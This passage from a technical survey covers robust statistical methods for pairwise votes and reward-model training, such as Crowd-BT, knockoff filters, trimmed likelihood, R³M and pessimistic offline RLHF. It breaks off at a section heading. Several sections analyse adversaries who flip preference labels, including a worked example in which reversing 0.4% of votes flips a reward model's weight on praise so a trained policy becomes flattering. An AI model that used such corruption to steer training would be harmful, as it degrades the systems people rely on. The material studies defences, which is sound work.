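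The analyst therefore needs information from outside the votes. Fixing η at 1 for a few trusted experts is enough if they judge some of the same items as the rest of the crowd. Starting the fit with η = 1 for every worker usually leads it to the right peak if most workers are reliable, although both peaks remain equally high.

Test questions with known answers, often called gold pairs, work without a reliable majority. In the example, if the analyst knows that A should beat C, the workers' success rates on that pair give starting reliabilities of 0.9, 0.58 and 0.1, which point the fit in the right direction. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 workers who cast 4,000 votes on 100 items, and measured the percentage of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

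| Workers' average η | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starting at 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 0.67 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.50 | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 0.33 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

When most workers reverse their answers, Crowd-BT without test questions produces nearly the right order, but backwards. Five test pairs correct this, even though they give only a very rough estimate of each worker's reliability. The 84.9% at an average reliability of 0.5 is partly luck, because good and bad workers were equally common and another draw could have reversed the ranking.

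Chen and colleagues suggest that an analyst without access to experts can make gold pairs from the data by taking pairs on which more than ten workers voted and at least 90% agreed. These pairs help to identify spammers, but they cannot show whether the majority's answers are correct or reversed, because a crowd of workers who all reverse their answers would also agree.

A prior, an assumption about workers' reliability made before seeing the votes, also breaks the symmetry if it favours good workers. In a second version of the method, Chen and colleagues use a prior equivalent to having seen each worker answer nine questions correctly. When most simulated workers were bad, this prior still produced reversed rankings, but one based on five test pairs did not.

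This second version also decides which worker should judge which pair next. When it ignored the value of learning about the workers, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because it gave many pairs to bad workers.

The gains on real votes were smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 votes on 491 texts. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, and the ordinary model 68.2%. About half the workers had an estimated η of 1, so there were few bad votes to correct.

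### Workers who favour one side

Some workers click the left-hand item whenever a pair is difficult, and others click it every time without looking. If the site places items at random, someone who always clicks left gives no information about the items, and Crowd-BT treats that person as a spammer. But the same person looks like an expert if the site tends to show the better item on the left.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, give each worker a constant γ_k for this habit. With votes Y of +1 or −1 as in HodgeRank, and i as the item on the left, they assume

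Y = θ_i − θ_j + γ_k + noise

A positive γ_k means that worker k favours the left. LMArena corrects for the side of the screen in a similar way, but with one constant for all voters. Most workers should have γ_k = 0, so Xu and colleagues apply the L1 penalty that they also use to find outlying votes. A worker's constant is easier to estimate than a single vote's error term because it draws on all of the worker's votes.

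Flagging anyone whose share of left clicks is far from half, the obvious alternative, would catch some honest workers. An honest worker with six votes has a 1 in 32 chance of clicking the same side every time, so a crowd of 346 such workers would include about 11 who did. In the reading data, two workers clicked left six times out of six. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs and the other on only three, and the method of Xu and colleagues flagged only the second. The model accounts for which item should have won, so it does not penalize someone who happened to see the harder text on the left.

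### Limiting false accusations

The penalty determines how many workers the method flags, and a rule that looks reasonable can flag mostly unbiased workers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 workers are biased, and a test catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 49 unbiased workers, who make up 71% of everyone flagged. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate. Xu and colleagues control it with a knockoff filter, a technique that Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015.

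The filter gives each worker a decoy. In the regression, a worker appears as a column of numbers that marks which votes are theirs. The decoy is an artificial column with the same correlations to the items and to the other workers, constructed without using the outcomes of the votes. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Fit the real and decoy columns together, starting with a penalty so high that every constant is zero, and lower it gradually.
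2. Record the penalty at which each worker's real constant first becomes nonzero, and do the same for the decoy. The worker's statistic W is the larger of these two penalties, with a plus sign if the real column entered first and a minus sign if the decoy did.
3. Find the lowest threshold t at which the number of workers with W ≤ −t is at most a chosen share q of the number with W ≥ t, and flag the workers with W ≥ t.

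For an unbiased worker, the real column and the decoy are equally likely to enter first, so the number of workers with large negative W estimates how many of those with large positive W are false alarms. If 40 workers have W above the threshold and 4 have W below minus the threshold, about 4 of the 40 are probably unbiased.

Xu and colleagues prove that a stricter version, which adds 1 to the count of negatives, keeps the false discovery rate at or below q. With q = 10%, this version flags either nobody or at least ten workers, because the added 1 would exceed 10% of a shorter list. The guarantee for the basic version is weak for short lists because it adds 1/q to the number of accusations before calculating the share that are false. Both versions need at least as many votes as there are items plus twice the number of workers, and the theory assumes normally distributed noise, which votes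 of +1 and −1 do not have.

In simulations with 100 unbiased and 50 biased workers and a target false discovery rate of q = 10%, the filter found 48 to 50 of the biased workers on average. The actual false discovery rate was between 9.7% and 12.6%, often slightly above the target.

Nobody knows which workers are truly biased in real data, but many of those that the filter flagged are clear cases:

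- **Ages of faces:** The filter flagged 17 of 94 volunteers, including one who clicked left 63 times out of 63. Allowing for the biases changed the order of a few close photographs and brought it nearer to the people's actual ages.
- **Reading difficulty:** It flagged 6 of 346 workers. Since this is fewer than ten, the result must come from the basic version, whose guarantee would allow more than one false accusation among six.
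- **Image quality:** For one picture it flagged 20 workers, 13 of whom had always clicked left. Xu and colleagues discovered that the site had selected the left button by default, so lazy workers had only to submit the form.
- **Attractiveness of colleges:** It flagged 36 of 340 voters, one of whom had clicked left 253 times and right 324 times.

After flagging workers, Xu and colleagues estimate those workers' constants and refit the scores without discarding any votes. This suits the voter who cast 577 votes, because that voter's bias is small and the votes are otherwise useful.

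### Workers with few votes

The filter also flagged three college voters who had cast only one, two and three votes respectively. With one vote, a worker's constant is just an error term for that vote, so there is no way to tell a habit from a disagreement.

Short sets of test questions can misclassify workers. If a site requires four correct answers out of five, someone who guesses passes 19% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time fails 26% of the time. Longer tests are more accurate, but the site has to pay for more answers it already knows.

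Some checks need no test questions. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (*Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, 2024) study workers who give yes-or-no answers about whether two photographs show the same person, but their checks could apply equally to left and right clicks. One check counts how often a worker repeats the previous answer or switches to the other one, then compares this pattern with those of three kinds of spammer: those who nearly always give the same answer, those who alternate, and those who guess. They set the cut-offs by simulation so that each test wrongly flags about 5% of honest workers.

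With about 80 answers per worker, the check missed fewer than 1% of the simulated workers who kept giving the same answer and about 5% of those who alternated, but it missed 82% of the random guessers. Even with 2,000 answers per worker, it missed 44% of the random guessers. An honest worker's answers also look like coin tosses when tasks arrive in random order and the two answers are equally common. This is the case for pairwise votes when the items are randomly placed on the left or right, so a worker's sequence of clicks can reveal repetition or alternation but not random guessing.

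Ba and colleagues recommend a second check, which refits a statistical model without each worker in turn and flags those whose removal changes the fit most. It caught all 12 spammers in a simulated crowd of 120, though each had given 80 answers. The refitting is slow for large crowds. Ba and colleagues also look for workers who finish unusually fast, but some good workers are fast too.

### The 2026 comparison

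Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues compared eight methods, including their own, BoRaEM, in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (August 2026). The FaceAge dataset has 250,249 votes by 4,091 workers on which of two people looks older. Passage, a version of the reading data, has 11,763 votes by 624 workers. The table gives the percentage of item pairs that each method ordered correctly before any artificial spammers were added.

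| Method | What it estimates about each worker | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | Nothing | 78.04 | 65.22 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Nothing | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| BARP | Bias for or against a group of items | 79.08 | 68.19 |
| FactorBT | How often features such as screen position decide the answer | 79.16 | 69.47 |
| Crowd-BT | Probability of not reversing the answer | 79.17 | 70.02 |
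| HTCV | Sensitivity to score gaps, with a normal curve | 79.17 | 69.30 |
| HBTL | Sensitivity to score gaps, with the Bradley–Terry curve | 79.20 | 69.53 |
| BoRaEM | As HBTL | 79.21 | 69.59 |

On FaceAge, all methods except Rank Centrality are within 0.2 points of one another. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions about pairs with large age gaps, which left little for the more complex methods to correct.

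The differences between methods became large when Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers who guessed, always chose one side or reversed their answers. These workers made up as much as 44.4% of the crowd. Rank Centrality, ordinary Bradley–Terry and BARP lost much of their accuracy. BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV held up best on FaceAge, followed by Crowd-BT. The paper counts FactorBT among the robust methods in its main results but among those that degrade in an appendix.

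Suh and colleagues had shown that guessers do less harm than reversers, and pairwise voting already gives some protection against guessers. In simulations from *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023), Elo scores from pairwise votes were more robust to random spammers than majority votes on single items.

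BoRaEM uses the same formula as HBTL:

P(worker k picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_k(θ_i − θ_j)))

A good worker has β = 1, a guesser has β = 0 and a worker who reverses their answers has β = −1. This parameter describes a different kind of weakness from η in Crowd-BT. A worker with η = 0.9 gets about 10% of votes wrong even when the answer is obvious, like someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button. A worker with β = 0.5 turns 3:1 odds into 1.7:1 but still gets the most obvious pairs right, like someone with a poor eye for detail.

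The new part is the fitting method, which replaces the likelihood in each round with a simpler quadratic function for which the best reliabilities and scores can each be calculated directly. On FaceAge, fitting took 6.6 seconds, compared with 83 for HBTL and 138 for Crowd-BT.

BoRaEM also uses a prior that pulls each β towards 0, so a worker with few votes has little weight. Suppose every worker starts at β = 0.8 and one of them has cast a single vote, for an item that leads by 1 unit. The first update would raise that worker's β to 2.1 without the prior, but lowers it to 0.4 with the prior. For a worker with 100 votes on pairs with the same lead, 73 of them for the leading item, the prior only lowers the updated β from 0.97 to 0.93.

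Shejole and colleagues prove that any solution their procedure settles on within a round is close to the best one for that round, but the proof requires conditions far from those in real data. All scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the best item would beat the worst only 55% of the time. The number of votes must also far exceed the number of workers multiplied by the number of items, a product of 37 million for FaceAge.

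The ranking can come out upside down here too, because changing the sign of every β and every score leaves the fit unchanged. In some of the simulations, β was equally likely to be positive or negative, so the votes could not determine which end of the ranking was the top. The methods that model workers still scored well, which suggests that a step outside the model set the direction. The FaceAge test does not need such a step, because its original workers were mostly reliable and always in the majority.

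Modelling each worker's reliability can also reduce accuracy. In simulations without reversers, ordinary Bradley–Terry and Rank Centrality beat BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT when votes were scarce, for example with 2,000 votes from 500 workers. Four votes per worker are too few to measure reliability, and the errors in those estimates did more harm than treating all workers as equally reliable. When half of the workers were reversers, the methods that model reliability did better even with so few votes.

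## Reward models fitted to mislabelled preferences

The preference data used to train language models often don't record who voted, so an analyst cannot estimate each worker's reliability. Cycles of preferences rarely reveal errors either, because in data such as HH-RLHF each answer appears in only one comparison. Yet mistakes seem to be common. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites earlier estimates that over 25% of HH-RLHF's votes are inconsistent.

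The analyst can still check each vote against the reward function, because the same function applies to all the prompts. Some methods discard the votes that fit badly, some reduce their weight, and some give each vote its own correction.

### Trimmed likelihood

Take again a reward function that is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and call the weights w. Trimmed likelihood chooses the weights together with a set S of votes to keep:

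maximize Σ log P(vote) over the votes in S, where S contains (1 − ε)n of the n votes

Trying every possible S is infeasible, so analysts alternate between fitting and discarding, as the trimming method for image and video ratings does with least squares. Each round keeps the (1 − ε)n votes that are most probable under the current weights and refits the weights to them by maximum likelihood. The process stops when the likelihood barely improves, though not always at the best S. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* that a version of this process still ends near the true weights for a broad family of models, including Bradley–Terry with features. Their adversary inspects the data and changes the labels of a share ε of the votes, but not the features. If ε is small and n is at least of order d/ε²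 for d features, the error in w is at most of order ε·log(1/ε). No method can do better than order ε. Earlier efficient methods reached only order √ε, though under weaker assumptions about the features. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, ε·log(1/ε) is 0.046 and √ε is 0.1.

The proof requires extreme feature values to be very rare. This condition fits a reward function with a modest number of features better than a long list of items that each have their own feature. With 1,000 such items, a vote between i and j lies about 32 standard deviations from the average in the direction that separates i from j.

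For single votes, ordinary maximum likelihood does about as well as trimming. A vote's surprise is at most 1, so under the same conditions a share ε of false labels changes the average push by at most order ε·√log(1/ε), and the estimate moves in proportion. Trimming is clearly better when each label is a count of m votes, because its error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√m. At ε = 1%, the bound for counts of 100 votes is about a seventh of the bound for single votes. Ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't improve with larger counts, because the adversary can falsify all m votes in a label.

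Awasthi and colleagues also allow the adversary to change the features, as someone who writes the answers can. They first discard votes with abnormal features and then trim as before. To identify the abnormal features, the analyst must know the covariance of the honest features, which is rarely possible for language model answers.

### How trimming distorts honest votes

Suppose A beats B 60–40 and every vote is honest. The first fit gives A a 60% chance of winning, so the least probable votes are B's 40 wins, and trimming 10% of the votes discards ten of them. The refit, on 60 wins in 90 votes, gives A a 67% chance, and the next round discards the same ten votes. The score gap has risen from log(60/40) = 0.41 to log(60/30) = 0.69, or from 70 to 120 Elo points. Collecting more votes does not reduce this error, because the procedure always discards a tenth of them.

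The trimmed estimate of 0.69 would be correct if the honest record were 60–30 and someone had added ten forged votes for B. If the forged votes were for A, the honest record would be 50–40 and the true gap 0.22, so ordinary maximum likelihood would be too high by 0.18 and the trimmed estimate by 0.47. Trimming is right only if the false votes go against the majority, and the 100 observed votes look the same whether they do or not.

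Trimming can even create a lead between tied items. With an uncorrupted 50–50 record, it discards ten wins of one item and gives the other a lead of 39 Elo points. Which item benefits depends on how the algorithm breaks the initial tie.

Trimming votes from many pairs together distorts the lopsided pairs most. Suppose one pair has a 60–40 record and an unrelated pair has a 90–10 record. Trimming 5% of the 200 votes removes all ten upsets from the second pair, which leaves its winner unbeaten with an infinite score.

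The theorem allows for this bias because it guarantees only that the error is small. Trimming a small fraction ε of the comparisons widens a single pair's score gap by about ε/(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning. If the favourite wins 60% of the time, trimming 1% adds about 0.025 to the gap.

### Weighting votes by their probability

Density power divergence, which Ayanendranath Basu and three co-authors proposed in 1998, keeps every vote but makes the improbable ones count for less. For a vote between i and j, let p be the fitted probability that i wins and f the fitted probability of the result that occurred, so f is p if i won and 1 − p if j won. The loss is

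p^(1+β) + (1 − p)^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) · f^β

where the analyst chooses β. As β approaches 0, minimizing this loss becomes the same as maximizing the likelihood.

To see how far a vote pushes the scores, suppose i won, and recall that p rises at the rate p(1 − p) as the score gap grows. The last term pushes the gap up by (1 + β) · p^β(1 − p). The other two push it down by (1 + β) · p(1 − p) · (p^β − (1 − p)^β). Subtracting, and doing the same for a win by j, gives

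push = (1 + β) · (y − p) · [p^β(1 − p) + (1 − p)^β p]

with y = 1 if i won and 0 if j won. The factor 1 + β is the same for every vote and has no effect. What remains is the vote's surprise, y − p, times the weight in square brackets. At β = 0 the weight is 1, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. Larger values of β reduce the weight most on lopsided pairs. The table gives the weight of a vote relative to a vote on an even pair.

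| Favourite's chance of winning | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The weight depends on p but not on who won, so on a 99–1 pair it reduces the influence of expected results as well as upsets. Any loss that gives correct estimates on honest data must have this property. At the true scores, the average gradient from each pair must be zero. Since i wins with probability p, a win for i must contribute a gradient proportional to 1 − p, and a defeat must contribute the same multiple of p in the opposite direction. Trimming is biased because it breaks this balance.

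When A beats B 60–40 and there are no other pairs, the estimator gives A a 60% chance of winning whatever β is, so it adds no bias and offers no protection against false votes. It differs from maximum likelihood only when the fit has to reconcile several pairs. Suppose A and B split 100 votes evenly and each beats C 90–10. If someone reverses ten of A's wins over C, maximum likelihood puts B 28 Elo points ahead of A, and the estimator with β = 1 reduces that lead to 16. If someone instead reverses ten of A's wins over B, maximum likelihood puts B 59 points ahead, and β = 1 increases the lead to 66. The estimator gives less weight to the votes against C, so the fit depends more on the votes between A and B, which include the false ones.

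The discount also loses information from honest votes. For example, if a reward function has one feature of weight 1, and half of the votes compare answers that differ by one unit of the feature and half by three, the estimator needs about 3% more votes with β = 0.2 and about 56% more with β = 1 to match the accuracy of maximum likelihood. The loss depends on the model. In the main example of *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026), which uses the same divergence to analyse life tests of products, the estimator with β = 1 is 92% to 96% as efficient as maximum likelihood.

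At β = 1 the method reduces to least squares on the probabilities, because the loss equals 2(y − p)² − 1. Yamasaki (2026) lists squared loss as a robust alternative to the likelihood for fitting Bradley–Terry scores in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, though the paper is about a different problem, learning the curve that turns score gaps into win probabilities.

### Graded answers and redescending losses

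*A discrete probabilistic model for analyzing pairwise comparison matrices* (Kurata and Hamada, 2018) applies the divergence to comparisons in which people say how many times more important one item is than another. These answers can take up to 17 values, so the balance condition no longer forces the method to reduce the weight of every answer about a pair equally, and it can give an outlying answer less weight than the others.

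Kurata and Hamada use a published set of 28 judgements on eight criteria for choosing a house. The judge rated criterion g three times as important as a, and a three times as important as c, which implies that g is nine times as important as c. But the judge also rated c six times as important as g. Under one of Kurata and Hamada's models, maximum likelihood makes g 1.1 times as important as c. The robust version raises the ratio to 1.8 with β = 0.2 and 2.7 with β = 0.5, moving the estimate away from the contradictory answer. Values of β above 0.5 tended to be unreliable on so little data. They also simulated ten judges, either mixing in random answers or including two judges who used only the ends of the scale, and report that the robust version gives more stable priorities when the data contain outliers.

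Fujisawa and colleagues apply this family of divergences to language models in a method called Hölder-DPO. They study how a flipped vote's influence changes as the vote contradicts the model more strongly. Under DPO, the influence grows towards a fixed maximum, scaled here to 1. C-DPO softens every label on the assumption that a share c of them are wrong, which lowers the maximum to 1 − c. R-DPO rescales the loss so that random flips at rate c cancel out on average, which raises the maximum to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c). With c = 10%, these maximums are 0.9 and 1.125. Under IPO, another variant, the influence has no maximum.

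In Hölder-DPO, the influence of a flipped vote falls back to zero as the vote's fitted probability shrinks, a property statisticians call redescending. This happens because the influence is multiplied by the fitted probability raised to a power γ. With γ = 0.5, a vote with a fitted probability of 1% keeps a tenth of its influence, and one at 0.01% keeps a hundredth. The density power estimator for Bradley–Terry scores is also redescending, since its weight on a pair tends to zero as the pair becomes lopsided.

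Fujisawa and colleagues then use the fitted model to estimate what share of the votes are flipped and which ones. They assume that flipped votes have almost no probability under the true model. That may hold for glaring errors, such as a vote for an answer that ignores the question, but it fails for close comparisons. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, a vote for B has a probability of 40% whether or not the voter meant it. Fujisawa and colleagues report that the method finds mislabelled votes accurately in controlled datasets, and that removing the votes it flags in HH-RLHF improves several training methods. The improvement is useful to developers, but it doesn't show that the removed votes were mistakes.

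### A correction for every vote

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each vote a correction δ, and call the method R³M. Let g be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The fitted probability of the vote becomes 1/(1 + exp(−(g + δ))), and the fit minimizes

Σ [−log P(vote) + λ|δ|]

over the reward function and all the corrections. The penalty λ, between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. For a given reward function, the best correction has a closed form:

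δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0)

A vote therefore receives a correction only if its fitted probability is below 1 − λ, and the correction raises that probability to exactly 1 − λ. For example, if the rejected answer's reward is higher by 4, the vote's fitted probability is 1.8%. With λ = 0.9, a correction of 1.8 raises it to 10%. Training a neural network already computes g for every vote, so the corrections add almost no computation.

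The vote in the example now pushes the rewards by 0.9 instead of 0.98. No vote can push them by more than λ, the same kind of cap that error terms produce for image ratings. A cap of 0.9 hardly limits a false vote, but a low cap distorts the fit to honest votes. With λ = 0.5 and an honest 60–40 record in A's favour, the fit gives A a 67% chance of being preferred instead of 60%. Trimming 10% gives the same result.

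Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the reward gaps is at most of order (s + N)/n, where s of the n labels are corrupt and N is the number of prompt-and-answer pairs. The bound assumes that every answer has a separate reward and that the rewards and true corrections are not too large. If s is no larger than N, corruption changes at most the constant. In HH-RLHF, however, N is twice n, so the bound is not useful. A model with a separate reward for every answer could fit each label in that dataset without contradicting any other.

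The theorem also sets the penalty so high that the corrections disappear. It uses λ = 1/n for a loss averaged over n votes, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. A vote would receive a correction only if its fitted probability were below zero, so every δ is 0 and the estimator is plain maximum likelihood. The bound is therefore for maximum likelihood, and any evidence that R³M can identify false votes has to come from the experiments.

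### What the R³M experiments measured

Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks, using preferences that a program generated from the true rewards. They scored each policy by its return as a share of the return achieved by training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

One kind of noise made the program's votes more random when the two clips were close in reward. At a medium level of this noise, the corrections raised the score from 0.67 to 0.85 on one task and from 0.41 to 0.65 on another. Another kind imitated short-sighted judges, who give more weight to what they saw last. The harshest kind reversed the most clear-cut votes. With about a quarter of the votes reversed, the ordinary loss scored between 0.08 and 0.21 on the three tasks and R³M between 0.16 and 0.26. R³M did better in almost every setting, but neither method performed well under that much targeted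 corruption.

Neutralizing false labels does not easily explain the gains under the random noise. Those votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with all rewards divided by a constant, so maximum likelihood is the right method for them. The corrections may instead have kept the network from fitting chance results too closely. Tuning could also have helped, because R³M has an extra parameter, λ, and Bukharin and colleagues selected settings by the performance of the resulting policy.

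They also added the corrections to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, on HH-RLHF and on a set of votes on summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results on 800 prompts per task. The model trained with the corrections beat its starting point in 64.1% of dialogues and 62.1% of summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for plain DPO. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these differences are suggestive at best. A two-stage method that trains once, filters the votes and trains again did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but worse than plain DPO on dialogues, and it takes twice the compute.

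R³M corrected 1.2% of the dialogue votes in HH-RLHF and 10.8% of the summary votes, and Claude 3 agreed with the corrected votes less often than with the others. These percentages depend on λ and on how confidently the model predicts each result, so they are not estimates of how many votes are false. Others have reported that 25% of the votes in HH-RLHF are inconsistent, far more than the 1.2% that R³M corrected.

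### Losses that prepare for the worst case

Distributionally robust losses train the reward model to do well on the least favourable data within a chosen distance ρ of the observed data, without trying to identify the false votes. If the mix of prompts or votes may vary within that distance, training gives more weight to the votes with the highest loss. This is sensible when those votes represent neglected kinds of prompts, but harmful when they are mislabelled.

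The name "distributionally robust" also covers Dr. DPO, whose loss instead gives less weight to votes that fit badly. Fujisawa and colleagues write this loss in a form that weights each vote by a power of its fitted probability.

In July 2026 Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, proposed varying only the label. The prompt and its list of answers stay fixed, and the adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other. The resulting loss is

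(1 − ρ) · (loss of the observed ranking) + ρ · (loss of the worst ranking)

The loss for a ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always lists the answers from the lowest fitted score to the highest, so finding it only requires sorting them.

With two answers, this becomes a loss for ordinary votes. If p is the fitted chance that the favourite wins, a vote against the favourite still lowers the score gap in proportion to p, but a vote for the favourite raises it in proportion to 1 − p − ρ instead of 1 − p. If A beats B 60–40 and ρ = 0.1, the fitted chance for A is 54%, which shrinks the score gap to 0.16. Trimming 10% of the votes widened the gap for the same record to 0.69. The loss fits a tie to any record closer than about 56–44. Shrinking the gap helps when false votes exaggerate a lead but hurts when they hide one.

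Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four AI-scored answers per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings either by swapping the two adjacent answers with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked answer to the top. The table shows Kendall's τ between the original ranking and the ranking from the trained model, Qwen3-8B (an open language model), on held-out prompts. TV-DR-DPO and KLDPO are robust versions of DPO that allow the data distribution to vary.

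| Training rankings | DPO | TV-DR-DPO | KLDPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% with close neighbours swapped | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| All with close neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% with a wrong answer on top | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
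| All with a wrong answer on top | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The two robust versions of DPO beat plain DPO on uncorrupted rankings and on rankings with neighbouring answers swapped, but did worse when a wrong answer was ranked first. This would be expected if they give extra weight to the votes the model fits worst, though the results were mixed on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

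With ρ = 0.05, the robust listwise loss beat plain Plackett–Luce in every corrupted setting but scored 0.015 lower on uncorrupted rankings. Most of the gains were under 0.01 and could easily be chance. With ρ = 0.10, it was worse than plain Plackett–Luce in every setting. An analyst who does not know how many rankings are wrong therefore has little guidance for choosing ρ, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. On this model, moving from pairs to whole rankings helped more than the robust loss. When every ranking had a wrong answer on top, even the best method lost about 60% of the agreement that plain Plackett–Luce reached on uncorrupted data.

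In a further experiment, a reward model supplied the labels by ranking answers that the language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote during training. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The model trained on lists of four won 23.8% of these comparisons with the ordinary loss and 28.9% with the robust loss at ρ = 0.05. With pairs and the ordinary loss it won 25.0%, so the longer lists helped only in combination with the robust loss. A reward model's mistakes follow from the votes that trained it, so they are not random, and a developer who uses one to label new data passes those mistakes on to the next model.

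## Training a policy on a corrupted preference dataset

A reward model can predict almost every vote correctly and still produce a bad policy, because training moves the policy towards whichever answers score highest.

Suppose a reward function has two features, an answer's accuracy and the amount of praise it gives the user. People vote on 10,000 pairs of answers. In 9,900 pairs the answers differ by one unit of accuracy, and the more accurate one wins 75% of the time. In the other 100 they differ by one unit of praise, and the answer with more praise wins 30 times. If someone reverses 40 of its 70 losses, the answer with more praise wins 70 times, and the fitted weight on praise changes from −0.85 to +0.85. Only 0.4% of the votes are false, and the reward function still gives the higher score to the answer people usually prefer in 99% of such pairs. But a policy trained on it will add as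 much praise as it can, which people dislike.

### Coverage and pessimism

Coverage is how well a dataset represents the answers that a policy would give. The data in the example cover accuracy well and praise badly. Researchers usually measure coverage with the matrix

Σ = average of (φ(a) − φ(b))(φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ

where φ lists an answer's features and the average runs over the compared pairs. This is the matrix H from the influence formula without the factors p(1 − p), averaged instead of summed. In the example it has 0.99 for accuracy and 0.01 for praise. An attacker who can change 1% of the votes can therefore falsify every vote about praise.

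Corrupted votes do more lasting damage in offline learning, where the developer has a fixed dataset and cannot ask people about the new answers the policy starts to give. The standard precaution is pessimism, which means considering every reward function that fits the data reasonably well and choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

If up to 1% of the votes may be false, the true weight on praise could be positive or negative, so either adding or removing praise could be a mistake. A pessimistic policy keeps praise at the level of some reference policy and improves accuracy. This prevents the false votes from increasing praise, but it also misses a real improvement, because people would have liked less praise.

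### Fitting the reward, then the policy

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, turn this precaution into methods with proven error bounds. They consider an agent that acts for H steps, such as a robot or a language model that writes an answer word by word. Each vote compares two trajectories, or records of the situations the agent met and the actions it took. They assume the reward and the probability of each next situation are linear functions of d known features.

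Mandal and colleagues consider an attacker who inspects the data and then alters the votes, the features or both in up to a fraction ε of the trajectory pairs. They call this Huber's model, but it is the strong contamination model because the attacker sees the honest data before altering it.

Their simplest method requires uniform coverage, which means that Σ is at least some constant ξ in every direction. It has four steps:

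1. Split the data at random into three parts.
2. Use one part to estimate the covariance of the honest feature differences, with a method that tolerates corruption.
3. In another part, discard pairs with abnormal features and fit the reward weights by trimmed likelihood.
4. Run a corruption-robust reinforcement learning algorithm on the remaining part, with the fitted weights as the reward.

The last step needs its own protection because the trajectories also show how actions change the agent's situation, and the attacker may have altered that information. Mandal and colleagues use an algorithm from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies data with numerical rewards instead of votes. Algorithms of this kind lower the estimated value of actions that the data cover badly. One penalty that the 2021 paper analyses is

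H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where φ lists the features of an action in a given situation and Λ measures how often such features occur in the data. The expression φᵀΛ⁻¹φ has the same form as the effective resistance in the influence formula, and it is large for features that the data rarely contain.

The theorem for this method requires ξ to be at least 5ε. In the praise example ξ is 0.01, so the theorem allows at most 0.2% corruption, half of what the attacker used.

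### Confidence sets

Few datasets cover every direction. A weaker condition compares the data with a target policy, the good policy that the developer hopes to match. It requires that, in every direction, the target policy's feature differences vary at most α times as much as those in the data. Mandal and colleagues call α the relative condition number. Under this condition, the data need not cover features on which the target policy never varies.

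Under this condition, the fitted weights can be far from the true ones in badly covered directions. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a confidence set of all weight vectors whose average log-likelihood per vote is within about 6εH√d of the best fit. With ε = 1%, one step (H = 1) and two features (d = 2), that margin is 0.085. Reversing the sign of the weight on praise lowers the average by only 0.003, so the set includes vectors with either sign on praise. Setting the weight on accuracy to zero lowers the average by 0.13, so every vector in the set gives accuracy a positive weight.

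The method then searches the set for the least favourable weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, estimates how changing the weights would affect that policy's advantage over a reference policy, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the advantage fastest. After many rounds, it averages the weights and trains the final policy on the average.

### Why weaker coverage costs more

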